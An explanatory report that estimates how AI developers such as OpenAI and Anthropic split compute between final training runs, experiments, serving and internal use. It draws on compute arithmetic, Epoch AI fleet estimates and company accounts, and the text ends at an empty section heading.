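# How AI companies divide their compute between training, research, customers and internal use

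## What an AI company uses its compute for

Compute is chip time used for artificial intelligence. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use specialised processors in data centres to build large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and code and then produce their own. Most of these chips can be used to train the next model, test research ideas, answer customers or run the models that the company's own programmers use, but time spent on one job is unavailable for the others. How a company divides this time therefore affects what it earns now and how good its models will be later.

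Five uses account for nearly all of an AI company's compute. A final training run produces the model version that the company releases. Experiments test ideas or prepare for a final training run, and they include runs for models that never reach the public. Data generation uses existing models to write training material for later models. Serving is inference (running a trained model to produce output) for paying and free customers. Internal use is inference for the company's own staff and agents, mainly for coding and research. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. Everything except serving counts as R&D compute.

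Denain and Wu (2026) argued in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, that the final training run is only the last step in a long process of exploration. Outsiders often overlook this exploration and picture only training and inference. Counting only final runs can make a company appear to be cutting back when its total development compute is growing. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 took less compute than the run for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that the whole development of GPT-5 probably took more, because OpenAI's R&D spending had grown in the meantime.

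### One idea, from first test to customers

Suppose a researcher suspects that models would learn mathematics better from worked solutions that contain a mistake and its correction. This hypothetical example follows the stages that Denain and Wu describe as preceding a final training run. She asks a coding agent to write the test code, which is internal use. An existing model writes a first batch of solutions, which is small-scale data generation. She then runs two experiments, training one small model with the new material and one without, and compares the two models.

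If the new material helps, she repeats the comparison with larger models, because a gain at small scale may disappear at a larger one. Many ideas are dropped at this stage, and the compute they used is still counted as experiments. If her gain holds, an existing model generates the solutions in bulk, and the company tests her change together with other candidates in a trial run before the final training run. Epoch AI noted in a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending that such trials are often called "derisking runs", and it left them out of the cost of the final run.

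The final training run comes next. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts (known as rollouts), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These runs are large. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for 90 to 165 days. After release, the company serves the model to customers and its researchers start using it too, so part of the compute used to develop the next idea will be internal use of this model.

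### Counting the operations

A dense model uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to process each token (a word or piece of a word). For each token, the chip multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. Inference therefore takes about 2N operations per token for a dense model with N parameters.

Training needs this forward pass and then a backward pass, in which the chip calculates how the model's error would change with each parameter and with each intermediate value. The second calculation lets it work back through the layers. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N operations per token, and training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

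| Stage of the example | Use | Model and tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small test models | Experiments | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens each | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Two larger test models | Experiments | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens each | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Writing the solutions in bulk | Data generation | 100 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²³ |
| Rehearsal | Experiments | 100 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ |
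| Pre-training in the final run | Final training run | 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Each trillion tokens for customers | Serving | 100 billion parameters | 2 × 10²³ |

The experiments behind this one idea use about a tenth as much compute as the pre-training, and nearly all of that goes to the rehearsal, which the idea shares with others. Experiments use a lot of compute in total because a company tests many ideas, repeats the promising ones at several sizes and sometimes rehearses more than once.

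Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so serving has used as much compute as the training run once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it trained on. In the example, that is 30 trillion tokens, or a month of traffic at a trillion tokens a day. This assumes that customers use the same model that the company trained. If they use a version with a fifth of the parameters, serving matches the training compute at 15D tokens.

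The formulas leave out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and becomes substantial in long agent sessions. For a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token, N should be the number of active parameters. The 6ND count also doesn't fit reinforcement learning, because the model generates a rollout token (2N operations) and may then be trained on it (6N). A token that goes through both steps takes about 8N operations, and a token in a discarded rollout takes 2N.

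### Where the uses overlap

Rollouts are used only for training, but they are technically inference, so a breakdown by type of calculation would group them with customer traffic. An agent that helps a researcher is internal use, but it may start a training job of its own, and that job is an experiment. Dividing compute by who started each job would count that experiment as internal use.

From here on, this report counts each chip-hour once, under the job it was for, whatever calculation the chips perform. Rollouts in a final training run count as part of that run, as does the inference of any model that grades them. Rollouts in a test count as experiments. When an agent launches a training job, the tokens the agent reads and writes count as internal use, and the job counts as an experiment. If the job counted as internal use too, that category would grow as agents took over launching jobs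 from people, even if the chips did the same work as before. Chip time spent on customer conversations still counts as serving if the company later trains on them.

A training run can be reclassified as an experiment if the company never releases the model. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), but never released it, so the run counts as an experiment even though it was the largest that Meta disclosed in 2025. Any split for recent months is therefore provisional. Companies may also define these categories differently. Reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending listed "training" and "research" compute separately, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how it distinguished them, so Epoch AI merged them into one R&D figure.

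### Three units and three different splits

Compute can be measured by the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out, by their capacity in H100-equivalents, or by the dollars a company pays for that capacity. H100-equivalents express the capacity of a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI calculates this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

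Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak rate that a job achieves, connects operations to chip time, and a rental price connects chip time to dollars. Denain and Wu use this conversion:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The article assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, its main text gives 5 to 20 per cent and its appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. This discrepancy suggests that outsiders know little about the actual figure.

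The example pre-training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations needs 5.6 million chip-hours on H100s running at 30 per cent of their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At $2 an hour, that costs about $11 million. Serving 30 trillion tokens takes the same number of operations, but at 10 per cent utilisation it needs 17 million chip-hours and costs about $34 million. Serving matches training in chip time and cost after 10 trillion tokens, so the 3D rule holds only for operations. H100-equivalents are based on the chip's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 16-bit figure, so an estimate that mixes the two peaks will be wrong by a factor of two.

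A whole company's split shifts in the same way. The next table shows a hypothetical company that uses half its capacity for serving and pays more for those chips because it rents them at short notice.

| Use | Share of H100-equivalents | Utilisation | Share of operations | Price per H100-equivalent-hour | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10% | 30% | 21% | $2 | 8% |
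| Experiments and other R&D | 40% | 15% | 43% | $2 | 32% |
| Serving | 50% | 10% | 36% | $3 | 60% |

Serving takes 36, 50 or 60 per cent of this company's compute, depending on the unit used to measure it. Two published figures for the same company can differ this much and both be correct, so the first thing to check about any figure is its unit.

H100-equivalents have another weakness as a measure of inference capacity. To generate a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore proposed an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

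A Russian-language news summary of the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that Nvidia's GB300 chip has eight times the inference capacity of the older H200, though the ratio is about 2.5 to 1 in H100-equivalents. If a company serves customers on GB300s and does research on H200s, with half its H100-equivalents in each, the GB300s provide about three-quarters of its inference capacity. The index is a model and has errors. In a test with the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the throughput that the index implied.

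### How much compute there is to divide

At the end of 2025, five developers led in total compute, counting R&D and serving together, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Assumed share of Google's chips |
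| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Power estimate in an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chips at its known data centres |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of processors Nvidia had sold and the power each one draws in a server. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gave 1.64 million chips. The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement lends the estimate some support, although their results for the end of 2024 were further apart (384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending).

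Anthropic had not disclosed its total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated it at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by taking the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic in a memo to investors and multiplying by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A rival's estimate deserves suspicion, and this one seems high given reports that Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. But two Amazon sites alone probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it rented many other chips, so a total above a million is plausible.

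To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI started with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, reduced that to the 3.4 million it thought were in operation, and assigned 46 per cent of those to DeepMind. The 46 per cent figure is largely guesswork. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, and Epoch assumed that DeepMind accounted for 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other. Nobody outside Google knows whether the finance chief was measuring compute in power, dollars or operations.

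Three features of these totals affect any estimate made by multiplying them by a percentage split. First, they measure the capacity available to a developer, including idle chips. Second, they are year-end figures for fleets that were growing fast. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady percentage rate from about 0.4 million to 1.74 million during 2025, it averaged only about 0.9 million over the year. Third, the totals don't cover the same things for every company. Epoch AI includes the compute cloud providers use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for it, but tries to exclude the compute Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's. That excluded compute may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and all of it is used for serving. If OpenAI divided its own compute evenly between R&D and serving, including Microsoft's would raise the share used for serving from 50 to as much as 60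 per cent.

The estimates date from September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which runs to 3 December, lists no newer edition. The fleets have grown a good deal since the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared with a reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025. Some of the growth is capacity that moved from one company to another. Since May 2026 Anthropic has rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents that the table still counts under SpaceXAI.

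## Estimating the split between research and customers from company accounts

Company accounts are the best public evidence of how an AI company divides its compute. A company that sells access to its models has to report what it spent on delivering them, and the rest of its compute spending must have gone to other uses. Until October 2026, outsiders could make this calculation only from leaked or reported figures. Anthropic then published its accounts ahead of a planned share sale, providing official figures for at least one leading developer.

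The estimate takes four steps:

1. Find what the company spent on compute in the period. Commitments to buy compute in later years don't belong in this figure, however large they are.
2. Subtract the cost of serving paying customers. This usually makes up most of "cost of revenue", the line for costs that a company incurs directly in delivering what it sells.
3. Subtract the cost of serving free users. They count as customers here, although a company may book the cost of their use as marketing.
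4. Treat the remainder as R&D compute.

Dividing the remainder by the total gives R&D's share of compute in dollars. Accounts alone rarely allow a finer breakdown.

### Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which describes a company's business and finances before it first sells shares to the public, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026, taking three lines from the filing and estimating the others.

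| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filing |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
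| R&D share of compute, at least | 51% | 66% | Calculated from the rows above |

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Free access accounted for at most another $0.64 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent of the total, for R&D. The same calculation gives about 51 per cent for the first half of 2025. Between the two periods, the cost of serving paying customers more than doubled, while R&D compute grew about fivefold.

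The R&D figures are minimums because both subtractions are as large as they could be. Tom's Hardware counts the entire cost of revenue as compute, although some of it probably paid for expenses such as customer support and payment processing. It also uses the highest possible cost for free access. If free access had cost nothing, R&D's share would have been 56 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 73 per cent a year later.

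R&D's share very likely rose, though by an uncertain amount. The two minimums don't prove a rise, because the true figure for 2025 could be further above its minimum than the 2026 figure is above its own. But for R&D to have taken 66 per cent in the first half of 2025, free access would have had to cost nothing and nearly a quarter of cost of revenue would have had to go on something other than compute. Even then, the share would have risen unless the 2026 figure was exactly at its minimum.

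Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so its accountants must use some rule to assign the cost of shared chips to customers or to research. If they changed the rule, the reported split would change even though the chips were doing the same work. Outsiders can't correct their estimates for this because, as Tom's Hardware points out, Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

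### Revenue per compute dollar

The filing also allows a simpler calculation, revenue per dollar of total compute spending. According to Tom's Hardware, this rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives $1.72 for the third quarter.

The table fills in the quarters in between. Some of its entries come from subtracting one published total from another or from applying the growth rates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The compute figure for the last quarter of 2025 uses a full-year total of $7.3 billion from a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

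| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

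Some reports give the inverse ratio, compute spending as a share of revenue. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts it at 201 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 55 per cent in the first half of 2026, or $0.50 and $1.82 of revenue per dollar spent on compute.

A reader might take the rising ratio as a sign that Anthropic was giving more of its compute to customers. In fact, the ratio is the product of two things:

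revenue per compute dollar = revenue per serving dollar × serving's share of compute

The ratio of a company's sales to its whole compute bill equals its revenue per dollar spent on serving multiplied by serving's share of compute spending. Counting paying customers only, the ratio was 1.14 × 0.44 = 0.50 in the first half of 2025 and 6.84 × 0.27, or about 1.82 using unrounded figures, in the first half of 2026. It rose because revenue per dollar spent on serving grew sixfold, while serving's share fell by about two-fifths. The ratio measures how well sales cover the compute bill, but it can't replace the four-step estimate.

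### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November to add results for July to September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue reached $16.96 billion and that the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on compute that it had booked only for short periods, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations.

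About half of the quarter's compute bill was therefore for short-term capacity. The total bill rose 78 per cent from the previous quarter while revenue rose 47 per cent, so revenue per compute dollar fell. Higher compute prices could explain the whole fall. If short-term compute cost about 50 per cent more than multi-year compute, the same capacity at multi-year prices would have cost $8.2 billion, and revenue per compute dollar would have stayed at about $2.08. This assumes that Anthropic bought little short-term compute in the second quarter.

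Neither Sacra nor the press reports on the amendment give Anthropic's cost of revenue for the third quarter, so the split for that quarter can only be estimated within a wide range. If serving paying customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as it did in the first half of the year, it took $2.5 billion, or a quarter of the compute bill. But Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds the capacity it has already booked. If all $5.0 billion of that short-term compute went to customers, serving them took at least half of the bill.

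The higher figure is probably an overestimate. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic manages its chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, so it may not have reserved short-term chips for customers. Still, R&D's share could have fallen after June, so anyone updating the estimate should check cost of revenue in the amended accounts before assuming the trend continued. The third-quarter figures are also unaudited, and Anthropic was still revising its prospectus when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

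### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It filed confidentially and then put off its listing until 2027. Its 2024 spending figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024 and journalists later reported on, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. By this estimate, R&D accounted for $5 billion of the $6.8 billion spent on compute, or 74 per cent.

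Epoch AI checked these figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. According to press reports, the company was losing a great deal of money, which is consistent with spending more than $6 billion on compute. If inference cost $1.8 billion, about half of revenue would remain after serving costs, which Epoch AI considered plausible. The check supports the general size of the figures but can't confirm how OpenAI divided its compute spending.

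Epoch AI estimates that R&D and inference took roughly equal shares in 2025. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's accounts for that year public and the *Financial Times* verified them. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Half of $34 billion is $17 billion, close to the reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, although the payments to Microsoft may cover more than compute.

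An even split of $16.3 billion gives about $8 billion each for R&D and inference. R&D's share fell from 74 to about 50 per cent even though OpenAI spent about 60 per cent more on it than in 2024. Keeping the share at 74 per cent would have required spending $12 billion on R&D. The even split is only approximate, but R&D's share would still have fallen if the estimate were off by five or even ten percentage points.

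No comparable split is known for OpenAI's 2026 compute, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI kept moving towards serving customers or turned back towards research, as Anthropic did.

### Why the two companies moved in opposite directions

The OpenAI figures compare 2024 with 2025, while the Anthropic figures compare early 2025 with early 2026. In 2025, the only year both cover, each company used about half its compute for R&D. The companies may therefore have been at different stages of a similar path, in which serving grows quickly when a product takes off and research catches up later. Anthropic's split for 2024 and OpenAI's for 2026 would help settle this.

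The table below counts free users as part of serving for Anthropic. OpenAI's inference figure presumably includes them too.

| | OpenAI 2024 | OpenAI 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Serving | $1.8 billion | About $8 billion | Up to $1.1 billion | Up to $3.0 billion |
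| Serving cost per dollar of revenue | $0.49 | About $0.62 | Up to $0.98 | Up to $0.19 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | About $8 billion | At least $1.2 billion | At least $5.9 billion |

Growing sales account for most of the change in OpenAI's split between research and serving. If serving had cost the same per dollar of revenue in 2025 as in 2024, its cost would have risen from $1.8 billion to $6.4 billion, even with no change in prices or the proportion of free users. R&D compute grew much more slowly than sales, so its share would have fallen anyway. Sales growth doesn't account for the remaining $2 billion or so of serving costs.

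Anthropic's sales grew even faster, but its serving costs fell from up to 98 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 to 19 cents. At 98 cents, serving would have cost about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the company's entire compute bill. The fall left room for R&D to grow, so the main question is why serving became so cheap relative to sales.

Free users took at most 5 per cent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025 and at most 7 per cent a year later. They can't explain a rise in R&D's share, because removing them from the calculation makes the rise larger. They may account for part of OpenAI's unexplained $2 billion, because ChatGPT has a free tier and a far larger audience than Claude, with more than a billion weekly users by August 2026 according to Sacra. OpenAI's cost for free users in 2025 is unknown.

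Price cuts can't explain why Anthropic's serving cost per dollar of revenue fell, because they reduce revenue for the same work and so raise that ratio. The cuts also seem to have been small compared with Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or less than 4 per cent of third-quarter revenue.

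The average price per token can rise even when no list price does, if customers switch to more expensive models. Sacra lists Anthropic's output prices per million tokens as $50 for Fable 5.1 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. If Fable costs less than five times as much as Sonnet to run per token, each customer who switches from Sonnet to Fable lowers Anthropic's serving cost per dollar of revenue. Testing this would require Anthropic's sales by model and the cost of running each one.

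**Efficiency.** Anthropic may have learned to produce more tokens from each chip. That lowers serving cost per dollar of revenue only if the company doesn't pass all of the saving on to customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through both lower prices and greater efficiency. Anthropic said it made such cuts "while preserving our margins", which suggests that customers received most of the benefit. These changes came too late to affect the first half of the year, and it is unclear how Anthropic and its customers shared earlier gains.

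Anthropic books much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and customers wanted more than it could supply. Tom's Hardware concludes that this shortage, as well as efficiency, kept serving costs low. The third quarter fits this explanation, since Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at higher prices rather than wait for cheaper capacity. Scarcity also helps a company keep its prices up.

A shortage of compute doesn't determine how a company divides what it has. In early 2026, Anthropic put about twice as much compute into R&D as into serving customers, though it could have served more customers by doing less research. The accounts don't show why it chose this split.

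Scarcity best explains the accounts, along with some mixture of more efficient serving and a shift to more expensive models. Dollar figures alone can't separate the last two. An outsider would also need the number of tokens Anthropic served in each period to work out whether the serving cost per token fell or the average price per token rose.

### How the estimates go wrong

#### A partner hosts and pays for inference

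Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and sells access to them through its Azure cloud. Epoch AI assumed that the $1.8 billion OpenAI spent on inference in 2024 did not include Microsoft's spending on inference for these services. It thought Microsoft's spending was significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's products reportedly earned more than Microsoft's equivalents.

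If Microsoft spent half as much on inference as OpenAI, including that spending would lower R&D's share for 2024 from 74 to 65 per cent. If it spent the same amount, the share would fall to 58 per cent. Leaving Microsoft's compute out shows how OpenAI divides the chips it pays for, and including it shows how all the compute behind OpenAI's models is used. Either treatment can be right if applied consistently across years. Counting Microsoft's compute in 2025 but not in 2024 could make R&D's share appear to fall from 74 to 40 per cent, whereas leaving it out of both years would show a fall to 50 per cent.

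Sales through partners can also distort revenue per compute dollar. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud platform that keeps $25, and the compute to serve that customer costs Anthropic $15. If Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the $25 as a cost, it reports $6.67 of revenue per dollar of serving compute. If it records only the $75 it keeps, it reports $5.00. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected regulators and investors to scrutinize this choice. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic puts the partner's cut under sales and marketing, which implies that it records the full amount. The choice doesn't affect the compute split, but it can make two companies' revenue ratios hard to compare.

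#### Free use appears as marketing

Anthropic's accounts divide compute spending among cost of revenue, R&D, and sales and marketing. Free access seems to fall under sales and marketing. An analyst who subtracts only cost of revenue from total compute will therefore count free users as research, and will put research's share at 73 per cent for the first half of 2026 instead of 66 per cent.

Subtracting all of sales and marketing causes a larger error in the other direction. Tom's Hardware's percentages imply that sales and marketing came to nearly $4 billion in the first half of 2026, and most of it was partners' fees and ordinary marketing. Treating it all as free use would reduce R&D's share to about 30 per cent. The free-access estimate matters more for a company with many free users, so OpenAI would be harder to analyse than Anthropic even if it published similar accounts.

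#### Costs are spread over several years

Companies sometimes amortise a cost, which means recording it in instalments. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and amortises it over two years. Its accounts will show $1 billion in 2024 and $1 billion in 2025, even though the company used all the compute in 2024.

Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, so it doubled the $1 billion that OpenAI recorded to estimate spending in 2024. Doubling also assumes that none of the $1 billion was an instalment for work done in 2023. If a quarter of it was, the spending in 2024 was 2 × $0.75 billion, or $1.5 billion, rather than $2 billion.

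| Treatment of the $1 billion | R&D compute in 2024 | R&D share |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $4.0 billion | 69% |
| Two years, with a quarter carried over from 2023 | $4.5 billion | 71% |
| Two years, nothing carried over (Epoch AI) | $5.0 billion | 74% |
| Three years, nothing carried over | $6.0 billion | 77% |

The range is much smaller than the drop to about 50 per cent in 2025, so amortisation alone can't have caused that drop. Amortisation matters more for a fast-growing company, because the instalments reflect earlier, smaller budgets. An analyst who corrects one year must also remove the deferred instalment from the next, or they will count the same compute twice.

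Owned and leased chips raise a similar problem. Anthropic has agreed to lease Google's TPU chips from Broadcom for about $161.2 billion, excluding interest, and more of that capacity will arrive from 2027. If Anthropic records the interest separately from compute, the compute line in its accounts will understate what those chips cost.

#### Dollars stand in for operations

The split in Anthropic's accounts is in dollars, and Anthropic doesn't publish the prices and utilisation needed to convert it into operations. In the first half of 2026, serving accounted for up to 34 per cent of its compute spending. If a chip-hour cost the same for serving and R&D, but utilisation was 10 per cent for serving and 20 per cent for R&D, then 34 per cent of spending would be only about 20 per cent of operations.

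Prices can distort the split just as much. If the short-term compute Anthropic bought in the third quarter cost twice as much per chip-hour as the rest, it would have provided about a third of the chip time for half of the money. If it all went to customers, the dollar figures would overstate their share of the chip time.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The four steps fail early for these companies because their AI work is part of a larger business. Google and Meta own many of their chips, so most of the cost first appears as capital spending and then as depreciation over several years. Cost of revenue doesn't isolate serving, since it also covers search, advertising and everything else the parent company sells. No public accounts give a split comparable to Anthropic's for any of the three.

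Epoch AI's guesses about how Google allocates its chips give a rough lower limit for the share of Google DeepMind's compute that serves customers. Epoch AI assigned 46 per cent of the total to DeepMind, including 17.5 percentage points from the cloud business's half. Those 17.5 points are about 38 per cent of DeepMind's compute, so if all of that part answers requests from cloud customers, serving takes at least 38 per cent. The other 62 per cent covers both research and the models inside Google's own products, and no public information separates the two. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the limit is useful mainly for testing other people's claims.

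Meta's assistant is free to most users and is built into apps that earn money from advertising. It brings in little direct revenue for accountants to match with the cost of serving it, so an analyst would need usage figures instead.

SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, further complicates the estimates because it rents chips to a competitor, Anthropic. Colossus 1, which Anthropic now rents, held about 45 per cent of the capacity that Epoch AI attributed to SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which is expected in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter.

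SpaceXAI may record the cost of these chips as cost of revenue, because it earns rent from them. An analyst who applied the four steps would then count them as serving, even if Anthropic was using them to train a model. The same problem arises with Google's cloud business, which also rents chips to Anthropic. Before estimating the split, the analyst should remove rented chips from the owner's total and count them under the company that uses them.

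## Separating final training runs from experiments

Company accounts can give a total for R&D compute, but they rarely show how much of it went into released models. Epoch AI estimates the compute for each released model, adds up the estimates and divides the sum by the total. The rest of the total is mostly experiments, but it also includes data generation, internal use and idle time on rented chips.

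### Pricing a final training run

The analyst lists the models a company released, estimates how many operations each took to train and converts those operations into dollars using chip utilisation and a rental price. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. With those ranges, a run of 10²⁴ operations could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million, even if the count of operations is exact.

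Denain and Wu handle this uncertainty by drawing 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, price and, where a company disclosed too little, the number of operations. Each combination applies the same utilisation and price to every model, because both depend largely on market conditions. Separate draws for each model would let errors cancel out and make the total look more certain than it is.

Final runs should be priced at what the company paid for the compute, because the R&D total they will be compared with is actual spending. Public cloud prices are often too high, and using a price twice the real one doubles the apparent share of R&D spending that went to final runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that cloud prices gave training costs about twice as large, on average, as a detailed estimate of hourly costs did, probably because developers own their chips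 or negotiate private deals.

A company pays for a training run months before it releases the model, so Epoch AI compares a year's spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later.

### OpenAI in 2024

For most of OpenAI's models, Epoch AI estimated the cost of training from a range for the number of operations. For GPT-4.5 it had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, so it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price per chip-hour. The table uses the geometric mean of each range and a price of $2.10 per chip-hour. For the models with a range of operations, it also assumes 30 per cent utilisation.

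| Model | Epoch AI's range | Cost at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days | $390 million |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10²⁵ operations | $44 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 10²⁴–10²⁶ operations | $20 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴–10²⁵ operations | $6 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | $4 million |
| o1 and o3 reasoning models | 1–30% of their base models' compute | $3 million |

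These add up to about $470 million, close to Epoch AI's own result of 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute. GPT-4.5 makes up more than four-fifths of the total, so the estimate depends mainly on that run. The run would have cost $130 million if all three of its inputs were at the low end of their ranges and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end, but both cases are unlikely. If the errors are independent, there is about an 80 per cent chance that it cost between $200 million and $750 million, which would put all final runs at roughly 6 to 17 per cent of R&D compute.

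Final runs would still have taken a minority of R&D compute even if the errors were much larger. If GPT-4.5 did cost $1.2 billion, every other model was at the top of its range and chips cost $3 an hour, final runs would have cost about $1.8 billion, or 37 per cent of R&D compute.

The choice of dates can distort the estimate more. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but probably trained it between May and September 2024. An analyst who counted only models released in 2024 would leave it out and put final training runs' share of compute at less than 2 per cent.

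The $5 billion paid for a year of research on everything OpenAI was working on, including later models, so it would also be wrong to treat ten times the cost of GPT-4.5 as its full development cost. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* makes the same point about GPT-5, whose R&D probably also helped with GPT-6.

### Two more companies

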